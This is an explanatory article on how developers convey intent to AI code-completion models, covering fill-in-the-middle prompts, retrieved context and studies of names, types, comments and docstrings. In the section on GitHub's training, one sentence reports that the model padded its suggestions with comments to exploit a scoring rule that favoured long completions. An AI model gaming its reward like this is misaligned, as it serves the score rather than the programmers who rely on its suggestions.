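# How developers convey intent to AI code-completion models, and how the models infer it

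## What a code-completion model does, and three ways to tell it what is wanted

Code completion is an editor feature that suggests code as the programmer types. In current editors, the suggestions usually come from a language model. The editor sends the model the code around the cursor, and the model returns a continuation, which may be the rest of a word or a whole function. The editor shows this continuation in grey at the cursor, as ghost text. The programmer presses a key, normally Tab, to accept it, or keeps typing to dismiss it. A model that works this way, without a request for each suggestion, is called a code-completion model.

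Whether a suggestion is good depends on the programmer's intent, which is what they want the finished code to do, even if they haven't written it down. Suppose a programmer has a billing file open and types the first line of a new function, `def total_due(orders):`. The function should add up what a customer owes, excluding cancelled orders. The model receives only the text of the file, so unless that text indicates that cancelled orders don't count, the model has to guess.

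To get the same function from a chatbot, the programmer stops, writes a request, reads the answer and copies over the useful part. With a coding agent, the programmer hands over a whole task, and the agent edits files, runs the code and may submit a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared project. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after projects adopt it, contrasts this repository-wide work with inline suggestions that the user can accept, modify or reject. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which measures the spread of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes completion as working on lines or blocks of code. For intent, who starts the exchange matters more than the amount of code, because a request to a chatbot or agent includes at least some statement of what the user wants, while a completion arrives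 unasked and the file may contain no such statement.

A suggestion has to arrive within a fraction of a second, because the programmer is still typing and it must still fit the characters before the cursor when it appears. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that at the editor maker JetBrains, only 31% of the model's runs led to a suggestion on the screen, and programmers accepted 31% of those, or about one run in ten. A wrong suggestion often takes no more than a glance to reject, though users complain of distraction.

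### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The completion system picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the suggestion is long enough.

Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *IntelliCode Compose*, a paper on an early Microsoft tool for completing whole lines, use as their baseline a version that needs only counting. Take the few tokens before the cursor as the context c. The probability that token m follows is

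P(m | c) = N(c, m) / N(c)

where N(c, m) is the number of times m follows c in the training code, and N(c) is the number of times c occurs there with anything after it. If `total += order.` occurs 1,000 times and `amount` follows it 600 times, `amount` gets a probability of 0.6. For a longer suggestion the probabilities multiply, each one taking the tokens already chosen into account. If the line ends after `amount` nine times in ten, the model gives `amount` plus a line break 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

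Counting fails for long contexts because almost every long stretch of code is new. The transformer, the type of neural network behind IntelliCode Compose and today's language models, computes the probabilities from a long context instead of looking them up. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of code. IntelliCode Compose was trained on 1.2 billion lines from more than 52,000 popular GitHub projects. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories, or project folders.

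This procedure favours whatever other programmers wrote in similar places. If most functions with names like `total_due` add up every order in the list, the model will probably suggest doing the same. The programmer's intent affects the suggestion only if it changes the text on which the probabilities depend.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text past the point where a person would consider the job done. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on writing single functions, they cut off the output at the first new line that began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign, because the model would otherwise have kept writing more functions and statements.

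An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and good responses to them. If the prompt says "leave out the cancelled orders", an instruction-tuned model will normally try to do so, whereas a base model treats the words as part of a document to continue and may well add another similar sentence.

*The road to better completions*, GitHub's account of training the completion model for its coding assistant Copilot, reports that instruction-tuned chat models do worse than completion models when there is code on both sides of the cursor. The chat models inserted text at the wrong point, repeated the code before the cursor (the prefix) and overwrote the code after it (the suffix). GitHub's own model beat a small OpenAI chat model on a test of filling gaps in functions. GitHub was judging its own product, but these errors are plausible for models trained to write complete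 answers to questions.

GitHub's model is not a plain base model either. After general training, engineers trained it on code from nearly 10 million repositories, then on artificial gap-filling examples, and finally with reinforcement learning, which pushes the model towards outputs that score higher. The scores covered quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early version of the scoring favoured long completions, and the model padded its suggestions with comments until GitHub penalised this padding. Training on such scores gives the model a general sense of what programmers like, such as short suggestions in the project's own style, but no information about how a particular programmer wants to handle cancelled orders.

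### Three channels

With only the first line of `total_due` to go on, a model might well suggest this:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders)
```

The programmer wanted this:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders
               if order.status != "cancelled")
```

Both versions are ordinary Python and run without error. They differ in one condition, which the programmer has in mind and can convey to the model in three ways.

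An explicit instruction is a request that the programmer addresses to the model. For example, the programmer might open a prompt box in the editor and type "add up the amounts, leaving out cancelled orders". A specially marked comment or a chat message can serve the same purpose. An instruction states the intent directly, and it works best with a model whose training included following requests. However, the programmer has to stop and ask, which makes completion less convenient.

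An in-file statement is text in the code that describes what the code should do. The programmer could write a docstring, the description at the head of a function:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    """Amount the customer still owes. Cancelled orders do not count."""
```

The docstring reaches the model as ordinary context, and nothing marks it as a message. It can work even with a base model because function bodies in public code tend to match the descriptions above them, so a body that skips cancelled orders becomes the more probable continuation. Comments, names, types and tests reach the model in the same way. The name `total_due` weakly suggests leaving out cancelled orders, since they are arguably not due, but a reader or a model could miss that.

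With inferred intent the programmer states nothing, and the purpose behind the suggestion is a guess from context. Suppose the billing file already contains this function a few lines higher up:

```python
def count_due(orders):
    return sum(1 for order in orders
               if order.status != "cancelled")
```

A model that continues the file in the same manner will probably copy the condition into `total_due`, giving the programmer the right function without being told about the condition. If the neighbouring function had been written for an audit and counted every order ever placed, following its pattern would have made the model more likely to write the wrong function. The wrong suggestion would appear in the same ghost text, with no sign that it was less reliable.

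The model receives all three channels as tokens in one sequence, and a single suggestion can draw on more than one of them. The channels can also be hard to tell apart, since a comment such as `# skip cancelled orders` can be a note to colleagues or a request to the model.

Programmers also don't always have a settled intent to convey. De Moor and colleagues, summarising earlier studies of completion users, distinguish acceleration, where programmers know what they want and use suggestions to write it faster, from exploration, where they use the tool to find possible approaches. In exploration, suggestions help form the intent. For example, a programmer might first think about cancelled orders on seeing the condition in the grey suggested text. The same studies found that novices sometimes drift, following suggestions that only partly match what they want and ending up in long rounds of debugging.

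### From single names to whole edits

Completion began with much smaller pieces of code. As late as 2020, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues wrote that most editors completed only the names of methods and library calls, or their arguments. After `order.` such an editor lists an order's methods and attributes, and the programmer picks one. This requires little inference about purpose, because the programmer still makes every decision. IntelliCode Compose extended the suggestion to a full line. In 2021, Codex wrote whole functions from docstrings, and a separate production version of it powered GitHub Copilot. A whole function body handles cancelled orders in a particular way, and the programmer has to notice which.

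Early Codex models wrote from left to right, continuing the text before the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to write a missing span using the text before and after it, which adapted completion to files that already have code below the cursor. In 2025 Copilot gained next edit suggestions, in which a model uses recent edits to predict changes to existing code.

For a time separate models handled these jobs. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (September 2026) describes one model that produces ghost text, edits near the cursor and edits farther away. In its main example, a programmer writing a program about feeding penguins has typed `class Fa`. Under the old arrangement the completion model always went first, and since it could only add to the existing letters, it proposed `FastingPenguin`. The new model can treat the last few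 typed characters as a mistake, so it replaces `Fa` with `Fish`.

### How much programmers use completion now

Coding agents have spread quickly since 2025. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 37% of respondents used them daily in April, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers alone, the figure was 40%. Both surveys show growing use, but their figures for daily use differ widely, perhaps because they reached different people.

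Good figures for completion are harder to find. JetBrains gives none, and those available come mostly from vendors. Truell (2026) wrote in *The third era of AI software development* that most users of the editor Cursor "never touch the tab key". In March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its completion feature, as of agents; by February 2026 it had twice as many agent users as Tab users. Truell was arguing for cloud agents that Cursor had launched the day before, and people who choose Cursor may be keener on agents than most developers.

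Copilot's users seem to have moved more slowly. GitHub called completion the assistant's most widely used feature in its account of the custom model, and in September 2026 Visual Studio Code still reported millions of users of inline suggestions. According to ITmedia's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese report on GitHub's annual statistics, 55% of Copilot's monthly active users now use its agent features, up from 35% a year earlier. The other 45% use only other features, presumably including completion. The figures suggest that completion is no longer the main way professional developers use AI, but that very many still use it daily.

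### Pass@1 and acceptance rate

Researchers measure completion models in two main ways. Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which the model's single attempt passes the tests: a model that succeeds on 60 of 200 tasks has a pass@1 of 30%. Chen and colleagues used it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a docstring and on average 7.7 tests. Because one attempt depends partly on luck, they generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would pass as

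pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. Codex reached a pass@1 of 28.8% and solved 70.2% of the problems when it had 100 attempts at each. These are figures from 2021 and say little about current models, but the gap between them still matters for completion. The higher figure assumes that tests are at hand to pick out the successful attempt. An editor normally has no tests for a function that the programmer has only begun, and it shows one suggestion, so pass@1 is the closer measure.

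Tests also capture only the intent that their author wrote into them. If every order in the test data for `total_due` is active, both versions of the function pass.

Acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept. It is about 31% for JetBrains' cloud completion and was 27.5% for Copilot in 2022. This measure comes from real work and needs no tests, but programmers may delete a suggestion soon after accepting it. GitHub at first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For example, most programmers would accept a suggestion that finishes the word `return` in `total_due`, though it would not determine how the function treats cancelled orders. GitHub now also tracks the number of accepted and retained characters, which excludes text that the programmer soon deletes.

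## What the model is shown when it makes a suggestion

For each request, the editor assembles a prompt, the text sent to the model, which the programmer normally never looks at. In the billing example, whether the suggestion leaves out cancelled orders depends largely on which other lines the editor sends with `def total_due(orders):`.

### From keystroke to request

*Open Source AI Editor* (2025), published when the Visual Studio Code (VS Code) team opened the source code of Copilot's inline suggestions, describes what the editor does after a keystroke. It first tries to avoid a new request. If the programmer is typing the characters an earlier suggestion proposed, the editor keeps showing the rest of that suggestion. Otherwise it looks for a stored suggestion that still fits. If there is none, it checks whether a request from the previous keystroke is still running, because the answer will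 probably suit the new text too.

The editor builds a prompt and calls the model only when all three checks fail. The prompt contains context from the current file, other open files and the project folder. The editor then tidies the indentation and syntax of the model's answer and decides whether to show one line or several.

Suggestions have to arrive quickly, which limits how much code the model can be shown. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes JetBrains' completion model of the same name. JetBrains aimed to answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds, and a request typically took about 400, or 700 at busy times. To meet that target, it chose a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and limited its context to 8,192 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about 800 lines for the code around the cursor, the material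 from other files and the suggestion itself. Some larger code models accept up to 128,000 tokens, but longer prompts take more time and money to process. If the billing file runs to 3,000 lines, the editor may have to leave out `count_due`, the neighbouring function that skips cancelled orders, even though it is in the same file.

### The fill-in-the-middle format

Copilot's prompts at first contained only the code before the cursor, as GitHub (2023) explained in an account of its improvements. A model that writes from left to right has no natural place in its input for code below the cursor. At OpenAI, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by rearranging the training text and leaving the design of the model alone:

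1. Take an ordinary file and cut it at two random places, which gives a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. Put a special token in front of each piece to mark which piece it is.
3. Join the pieces in the order prefix, suffix, middle, and add a token that marks the end.
4. Train the model to predict each next token of the result, as with any other text.

Because the middle now comes last in the training sequence, the model learns to estimate P(middle | prefix, suffix) instead of only P(middle | prefix). It also learns from the end token to stop where the new text joins the suffix. Every existing file can supply examples without labeling.

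Bavarian and colleagues rearranged half of their training documents and found that the models wrote ordinary left-to-right code just as well as models without this training. They also claimed that even a 90% share does no harm, but Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* that a 70% share with random cuts weakened left-to-right writing. The developers of several well-known code models have kept the share at half, as JetBrains did for Mellum.

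Where training examples are cut also affects what the model later suggests. A random cut can fall inside a word, which helps the model learn to complete a name when a programmer pauses halfway through it. It can also leave a gap that starts in one statement and ends in another, which few people would write in one go. Gong and colleagues instead cut out complete units of syntax, such as a condition or a block of statements, for most of their examples, and scored up to 5 percentage points higher on standard gap-filling tests. JetBrains trained Mellum first on random cuts and then on realistic ones, such as a whole function body or loop body, with a limit of 700 characters. After the second round, Mellum wrote 7 to 8 lines per suggestion on average, down from about 16.

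When the programmer pauses after the first line of `total_due`, the editor builds the same arrangement and leaves the middle empty. With descriptions in place of the special tokens, the prompt looks like this:

```
(marker: prefix)
# billing.py
def count_due(orders):
    return sum(1 for order in orders
               if order.status != "cancelled")

def total_due(orders):
(marker: suffix)

def send_invoice(customer):
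    number = count_due(customer.orders)
    total = total_due(customer.orders)
    print(f"{number} orders, {total:.2f} to pay")
(marker: middle)
```

The model continues from the last marker, and whatever it writes before the end token becomes the suggestion.

Many models also accept the suffix first, then the prefix, then the middle. Bavarian and colleagues introduced this order to save computation. A server can store its intermediate results for the tokens at the start of a prompt and reuse them as long as those tokens stay the same. If the prefix comes first, each character the developer types changes it, and the server has to process the whole suffix again. If the suffix comes first, the server can reuse its results for the suffix. Models also did slightly better on gap-filling tests with this order, and the developers of *Seed-Coder* (2025), a code model, found the same. They suggest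 this is because the code on either side of the gap then lies at opposite ends of the input, where models' attention tends to be strongest.

### What the suffix adds

The suffix in the example never mentions cancelled orders, but it contains evidence that `total_due` should skip them. `send_invoice` passes the customer's complete list to `total_due`, so any filtering has to happen inside `total_due`. `send_invoice` also prints the total next to the result of `count_due`, which skips cancelled orders, so the invoice would be inconsistent if the total covered a different set of orders. If `send_invoice` had removed the cancelled orders before the call, a plain sum would have been correct. The suffix also formats the result with two decimals, so `total_due` must return a number.

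When GitHub added the suffix (the code after the cursor) to Copilot's prompts, programmers accepted 10% more, in relative terms, of the suggestions they saw. In *CARET*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave a small model only the code before the cursor and had it write ten candidates for the next line. They then chose among the candidates based on how often each had come up and how probable it made the suffix. The chosen line was identical to the original in 32.3% of tasks, compared with 27.6% when the model wrote its single most likely answer. In one example, which also drew on code from other files, most candidates read `get_by_id(1)`. The suffix used `order1.id`, and the method picked the correct `get_by_id(order1.id)`.

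A model needs training to use the suffix well. In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) asked an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters to fill gaps in the HumanEval functions, given a written request containing the prefix and suffix. It succeeded on 23.5% of tasks, and on 64.4% after further training on about a million gap-filling examples. The trained model still sometimes repeated the beginning of the suffix when the gap started or ended in the middle of a line. Trimming such overlaps raised the score on random gaps from 34.2% to 43.0%, so editors have good reason to clean up a model's output before showing it.

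### Code from other files

The billing file may not contain everything the function needs. If `count_due` were missing, the model would have to guess whether the project records a cancellation in a field called `cancelled`, as a `status` with the value "canceled", or in some other way. The answer is probably in another file, where the project defines an order.

Early versions of Copilot put such material into the prefix as comments. In *copilot internals*, thakkarparth007 reverse-engineered the extension and recovered a prompt that begins with a comment giving the current file's path, followed by a commented-out snippet from a neighbouring file. This works with a base model because comments containing code are common in public repositories.

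The editor has to find the right snippet quickly. In one of JetBrains' methods, the software collects files in order of their distance from the current one, counted in steps through the folders, and adds files the programmer opened recently. It splits these files into overlapping windows of lines and compares each window with the code around the cursor. The score is the number of distinct tokens they share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. If the code around the cursor has 20 distinct tokens, a window has 30 and they share 10, the score is 10 / (20 + 30 − 10) = 0.25. The highest-scoring windows go into the prompt.

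Pavlichenko and colleagues prefer this measure to comparisons of meaning because it takes very little computation. However, shared words are only a rough guide to what the programmer needs. An audit function in another file that adds up every order would score high because it shares almost all its words with `total_due`, but it would be the wrong example to follow. *RepoShapley* (2026), a paper on filtering retrieved snippets, notes that a snippet can look relevant and still make the completion worse if it implements something that conflicts with the intended code, and that some snippets help only in combination with others.

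### The layout of Copilot's 2026 prompt

A recent prompt in full appears in Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the technical report on the model that handles both ghost text and changes elsewhere in the code. The prompt has five parts in a fixed order: snippets that the programmer viewed recently, the current file, the recent edits, the cursor position and a closing instruction. With plain headings in place of the special tokens, a prompt for `total_due` in this layout would look roughly like this:

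```
RECENTLY VIEWED SNIPPETS
/shop/orders.py
11|class Order:
12|    amount: float
13|    status: str  # "active" or "cancelled"

CURRENT FILE
/shop/billing.py
0|def count_due(orders):
1|    return sum(1 for order in orders
2|               if order.status != "cancelled")
3|
4|def total_due(orders):
5|
6|def send_invoice(customer):
7|    number = count_due(customer.orders)
8|    total = total_due(customer.orders)
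9|    print(f"{number} orders, {total:.2f} to pay")

EDIT HISTORY
/shop/billing.py
-    return len(orders)
+    return sum(1 for order in orders
+               if order.status != "cancelled")

CURSOR
4|def total_due(orders):(cursor)

INSTRUCTION
(continue the developer's work as a list of changes)
```

The model now receives the whole file with numbered lines, instead of a separate prefix and suffix. Its answer is a list of changes, each of which must name a file and a line, and the numbers let the model copy a position from the prompt without counting lines.

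The edit history is a diff, which marks each line the programmer removed with a minus sign and each line they added with a plus sign. In this example, the programmer has just changed `count_due` to skip cancelled orders. The current file contains only the result of that change, but the diff also shows that the condition is new, which makes it more likely that the programmer wants it in the next function too.

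The cursor position comes after all the code in the prompt so that the server can reuse earlier computation. The cursor moves on nearly every keystroke, and if it were marked inside the file, the server would have to process everything after the marker again. Putting it at the end means the file and the edit history can stay the same from one request to the next. The saving is probably smaller during typing than when the cursor only moves, since each new character also changes a line of the file. Microsoft also saves time by sending the model a likely beginning for its answer (the file, the line number and the current line), which the model can check faster than it can write. In a load test with 16 simultaneous users, an earlier version of the model took 577 milliseconds on average when it was sent this beginning and 724 when it wasn't.

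Microsoft's engineers wrote the closing instruction, which is the same for everyone and contains nothing about what the individual programmer wants. It tells the model to return an empty answer if it finds no good change. Some formats, such as the one in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025), have a separate slot for the programmer's own request.

Other model developers have also moved from filling gaps to writing changes. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained on two formats. One puts the usual three pieces inside a chat message. The other is a search-and-replace format, in which the model writes a change to existing text. The search-and-replace format worked better, probably because the general training data already contained many proposed code changes in a similar form.

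### How much other files help

Wang, He and colleagues measured how adding code from other files affected six small open models. They counted an answer as correct only if its first line was identical to the line in the original project. The table gives the results for the DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters. Keyword search here means BM25, a standard method that favours passages sharing words, especially rare ones, with the code before the cursor.

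| Test | Current file only | With keyword search | With the best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines chosen because they depend on other files | 9.5% | 18.0% | 39.2% |
| Lines from ordinary project code | 31.3% | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| Calls to the project's own functions | 28.0% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

The benefit thus depends heavily on the line. A good search quadrupled the score for code that relies on names defined elsewhere, but added only about three points for lines from ordinary project code. No search method was best on all three tests. Combining two kinds of retrieved context in one prompt lowered the score on ordinary lines to 27.0%, below the score from sending the current file alone. The prompts left out the suffix, which in a real editor might supply some of the same information, so the gains in everyday use may be smaller. Because these models are small and no longer recent, the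 differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves.

Code from other files also makes some right completions wrong, which the net gain doesn't show. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a model of the same family and size on 3,000 Python tasks. Code from other files turned 189 wrong completions into right ones and 130 right ones into wrong ones, a net gain of 59, or two percentage points. In Java the counts were 351 and 131. After they trained the model to make better use of such code, the Python losses fell to 41. The gains rose to 709, but these were counted against the untrained model with only the current file, so much of the increase may come from the training in general.

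On JetBrains' internal test, the average share of each suggestion that matched the original code from the first line onward rose from 0.48 to 0.63 after the second round of training. That round introduced both realistic cuts and project context, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from each.

### What the prompt leaves out

The reason for leaving out cancelled orders may be a finance department request recorded in a ticket (an entry in the team's task tracker), something a colleague mentioned in a meeting, a rule in a file that the search did not pick, or an unwritten convention that everyone on the team knows. If the open code contains no trace of the rule either, the prompt is the same as it would be if the company did charge for cancelled orders.

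The information in the prompt limits how often any model can suggest what the programmer wants. Suppose the editors of 100 programmers send exactly the same prompt, but 70 of the programmers want cancelled orders left out and 30 want them included. A model that offers one suggestion can be right for at most 70 of them, because nothing in its input separates the two groups. In general, if P(i | prompt) is the share of programmers with intent i among those whose editors send a given prompt, the chance of a correct suggestion is at most the largest of these shares. A stronger model can get closer to this limit by better estimating which intent is most common, but only more information in the prompt can raise it.

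The editor could in principle add some of the missing information, such as the text of a ticket. A coding agent can search the whole project and read the ticket before it writes anything, but this takes far longer than a pause in typing. Even a keyword search took 0.1 seconds in the tests by Wang, He and colleagues, a fifth of JetBrains' target for the entire request. Researchers have also concentrated on information from the code itself. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence*, reviewed 146 studies of how programming tools use context and found that the most common kinds were source code, diagrams of its syntax and records of changes to it. None of these methods can use an unwritten convention until someone writes it down, and for a completion model the quickest place to do that is the file the programmer already has open.

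## Comments, docstrings, names, types and tests as statements of intent

A programmer can express the rule about cancelled orders in the function's name, its types, a comment, a docstring or a test. These in-file statements differ in how much of the rule they can express and in how closely code in the training data tends to match them.

Consider the least informative way to start the function:

```python
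def calc(data):
```

This line could introduce a function that adds, counts, averages or reformats. The original first line, `def total_due(orders):`, rules most of these out. It suggests a sum of money over a list of orders but doesn't specify which orders to include.

### How a line of text changes the prediction

A base model learns which function bodies tend to follow which text. If t is the text above the cursor and b a possible body, Bayes' rule gives

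P(b | t) ∝ P(t | b) × P(b)

Here P(b) is how common that body is under a first line like this one, and P(t | b) is how often programmers write text like t above a body like b. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards values that satisfy this formula, although the model does not carry out the calculation.

As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 functions in the training data that begin like `total_due`, 80 add up every order and 20 leave out the cancelled ones. The comment `# skip cancelled orders` appears above 40% of the functions that leave them out (8 functions) and 1% of the others (0.8). With the comment in the file, the chance that the body leaves out cancelled orders rises from 20% to 8 / 8.8, or 91%.

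Suppose the comment `# add up the orders` appears above 30% of the functions that add up everything (24 functions) and 15% of the functions that leave out cancelled orders (3 functions). Adding the comment lowers the chance of the wanted body from 20% to 3 / 27, or 11%. The comment isn't false, but programmers who filter a list often mention it, so omitting the condition counts as evidence against a filter. A hasty comment can therefore make the wanted body less likely than no comment would.

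### Names

The programmer can put the condition into the name:

```python
def total_due_excluding_cancelled(orders):
```

A model that continues this line will very probably write some kind of filter. The name doesn't show which field records a cancellation, and every later call repeats the name's 29 characters, which is a reason to keep names short and put the details elsewhere.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, measured how much models depend on names. They took Python problems from HumanEval, removed the written descriptions, and asked the model to complete each function from its first line and the beginning of its body. They then replaced the function and variable names with similar names, neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, or misleading names from an unrelated function, without changing what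 the code does. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Placeholder names changed the scores by about four points at most, and one model did better with them. Misleading names lowered the scores by 11 to 29 points. The models could evidently work from the code when the names were uninformative, but they often relied on misleading names.

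Another test in the study supports this reading. The researchers showed each model a function and two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to the unrelated function that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o mini picked the correct description 99% of the time with either original names or placeholders, and 76% of the time with misleading names. When the models were instead asked for a variable's type, which the code itself determined, renaming the variable changed accuracy by only about three percentage points in either direction.

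Names thus seem to matter most when the rest of the code doesn't make its purpose clear, as in an empty function. In the completion test, the model could already see the start of the body, with its operations and constants. A programmer who pauses after `def total_due(orders):` gives the model less information, so the name probably matters more there than the small drop in performance with placeholders suggests. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and all are chat models rather than completion models.

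*When Names Disappear* (2025) similarly reports that models summarised a class by its purpose, for example as a caching mechanism, when they saw the original names, but often narrated the code line by line when the names were meaningless. Chen and colleagues found an earlier form of this dependence on names when they trained a variant of Codex to write docstrings for existing functions. One of its most common errors was to rely on the function's name and invent a problem unrelated to the function's body.

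*Variable Naming Impact on AI Code Completion* tested eight small models on 500 Python examples under seven naming schemes. Completions were most similar to the original code when variables had descriptive names (a score of 0.874) and least similar when names were obfuscated (0.802). The same model renamed the variables and judged the similarity, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the direction of the gap agrees with the other results.

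### Types

Python and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, let programmers annotate values with their types:

```python
def total_due(orders: list[Order]) -> float:
```

The annotation specifies that every element is an `Order` and that the result is a number. If the prompt also includes the definition of `Order`, the model can use the real field names, `amount` and `status`, instead of guessing them. The annotation doesn't show which orders to count, because both versions of the function take a list of orders and return a number. A type checker therefore won't flag the wrong version.

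A more specific type could express the rule. If the project defined an `ActiveOrder` type and the function took `list[ActiveOrder]`, the caller would already have removed the cancelled orders, and a plain sum would be correct.

In *Enriching Source Code with Contextual Data for Code Completion Models*, van Dam, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) of Delft University of Technology found that type annotations made completion worse. They collected 704 popular TypeScript projects and used the TypeScript compiler to make three versions of the code, one without annotations, one with the programmers' own annotations (31% of those possible) and one with nearly every annotation the compiler could infer (96%). They combined each version with five treatments of comments to make 15 datasets. They trained two models, UniXcoder and CodeGPT, separately on every dataset and used a third, InCoder, without further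 training. Each model saw the code before a random point in a line and had to write the rest of the line.

The table shows how often the answer matched the original exactly, in percent. The figures for comments come from the code without annotations.

| Condition | UniXcoder | CodeGPT | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations, no comments | 65.3 | 63.4 | 33.3 |
| Programmers' own annotations | 58.9 | 60.3 | 32.0 |
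| Nearly all possible annotations | 59.9 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| Single-line comments only | 65.8 | 62.9 | 32.3 |
| Multi-line comments only | 69.3 | 66.9 | 34.9 |
| Documentation blocks only | 65.2 | 63.7 | 33.3 |

All three models did best without type annotations. Typed lines can be longer and so harder to reproduce exactly, but length doesn't fully explain the result, because UniXcoder also predicted single tokens better without annotations (78.3% against 70.8%). Van Dam and colleagues suspect that annotations took up input space that other code could have used. UniXcoder accepted at most 936 tokens of input.

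The differences are statistically reliable but small. Their size was measured with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random result from one group beats a random result from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It runs from −1 to 1, and no comparison of annotations exceeded 0.081. By a common convention, anything below 0.147 is negligible. If lack of space caused the differences, the harm should be even smaller for current models, which read thousands of tokens. The finding is therefore weak evidence that annotations harm completion today. It does suggest that annotations gave the models little that they could not get from the surrounding code.

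### Comments

A one-line comment can contain exactly the missing condition:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    # skip cancelled orders
```

The comment still leaves the model to infer which field to check, and it doesn't cover refunded orders or unpaid deposits. In the billing file, the neighbouring function `count_due` supplies the field, so the completion depends on both the comment and the surrounding code.

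In the Delft results, short comments made little difference. Multi-line comments raised the share of exact matches by 1.6 to 4 points, with small effect sizes. Documentation blocks, the TypeScript counterpart of docstrings, changed almost nothing. Van Dam and colleagues conclude that free prose helps but structured lists of parameters don't. The test may understate the benefit of comments because its completion points are placed at random in finished files. In the middle of a function, the lines just above the completion point contain much of what a model needs. A comment helps more when the programmer has written nothing else yet.

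Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested that situation with harder problems. They had three strong models solve programming-contest tasks and begin each solution with a block of comments. They then placed only the comments at the start of a smaller model's answer and let it write the code. Comments from correct solutions raised the smaller models' pass@1 by 17.2 percentage points on average, with gains in all twelve pairings of a strong and a small model. Comments of the same form about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, so the gain came from the comments' content.

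In further variants, paraphrasing or shortening the comments did no harm, but removing task-specific details did. Shuffling the lines preserved about two thirds of the gain, which suggests that the models used the comments mostly as a set of separate facts about the solution. Changing one step to a wrong one eliminated the gain.

These comments stated an intent but also revealed how to solve a difficult problem. Adding up orders is easy, and a comment above `total_due` only selects one of two easy functions, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over. The finding about specific details probably does, because `# skip cancelled orders` contains the one fact the model lacks, while `# compute the total` only repeats the function's name.

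Pan and colleagues also tried ten prompts that asked 14 models to write helpful comments for themselves before the code. The best prompt recovered about 24% of the gain from the outside comments.

### Docstrings

A docstring has room for the purpose, the exception and an example:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    """Return the amount the customer still owes.

    Cancelled orders do not count.

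    >>> total_due([Order(30.0, "active"), Order(12.0, "cancelled")])
    30.0
    """
```

Chen and colleagues say Codex can write functions from docstrings because code typically comes right after a docstring. When they trained Codex further on functions that correctly did what their docstrings described, pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

Chen and colleagues also tested how the pass rate changes as a docstring asks for more operations. They defined 13 simple operations on a string of text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them into docstrings of increasing length. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. If the model's chance of getting each step right were the same and independent of the other steps, that chance would be between about one third and one half. Chen and colleagues contrasted this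 with human programmers, who can carry out a chain of any length once they can manage a chain of two.

Codex also applied operations to the wrong variables. One docstring asked it to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of the four numbers. Codex subtracted 4 from x only and returned the product of two numbers. A docstring for `total_due` could lead to the same kind of error if it asked the model to leave out cancelled orders, discount the shipped ones and deduct any deposit.

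These results are for a model from 2021, and current models follow far longer descriptions. Reliability at each step still matters, because under the formula a chain of ten steps with p = 0.99 succeeds about 90% of the time, and a chain of fifty about 60%.

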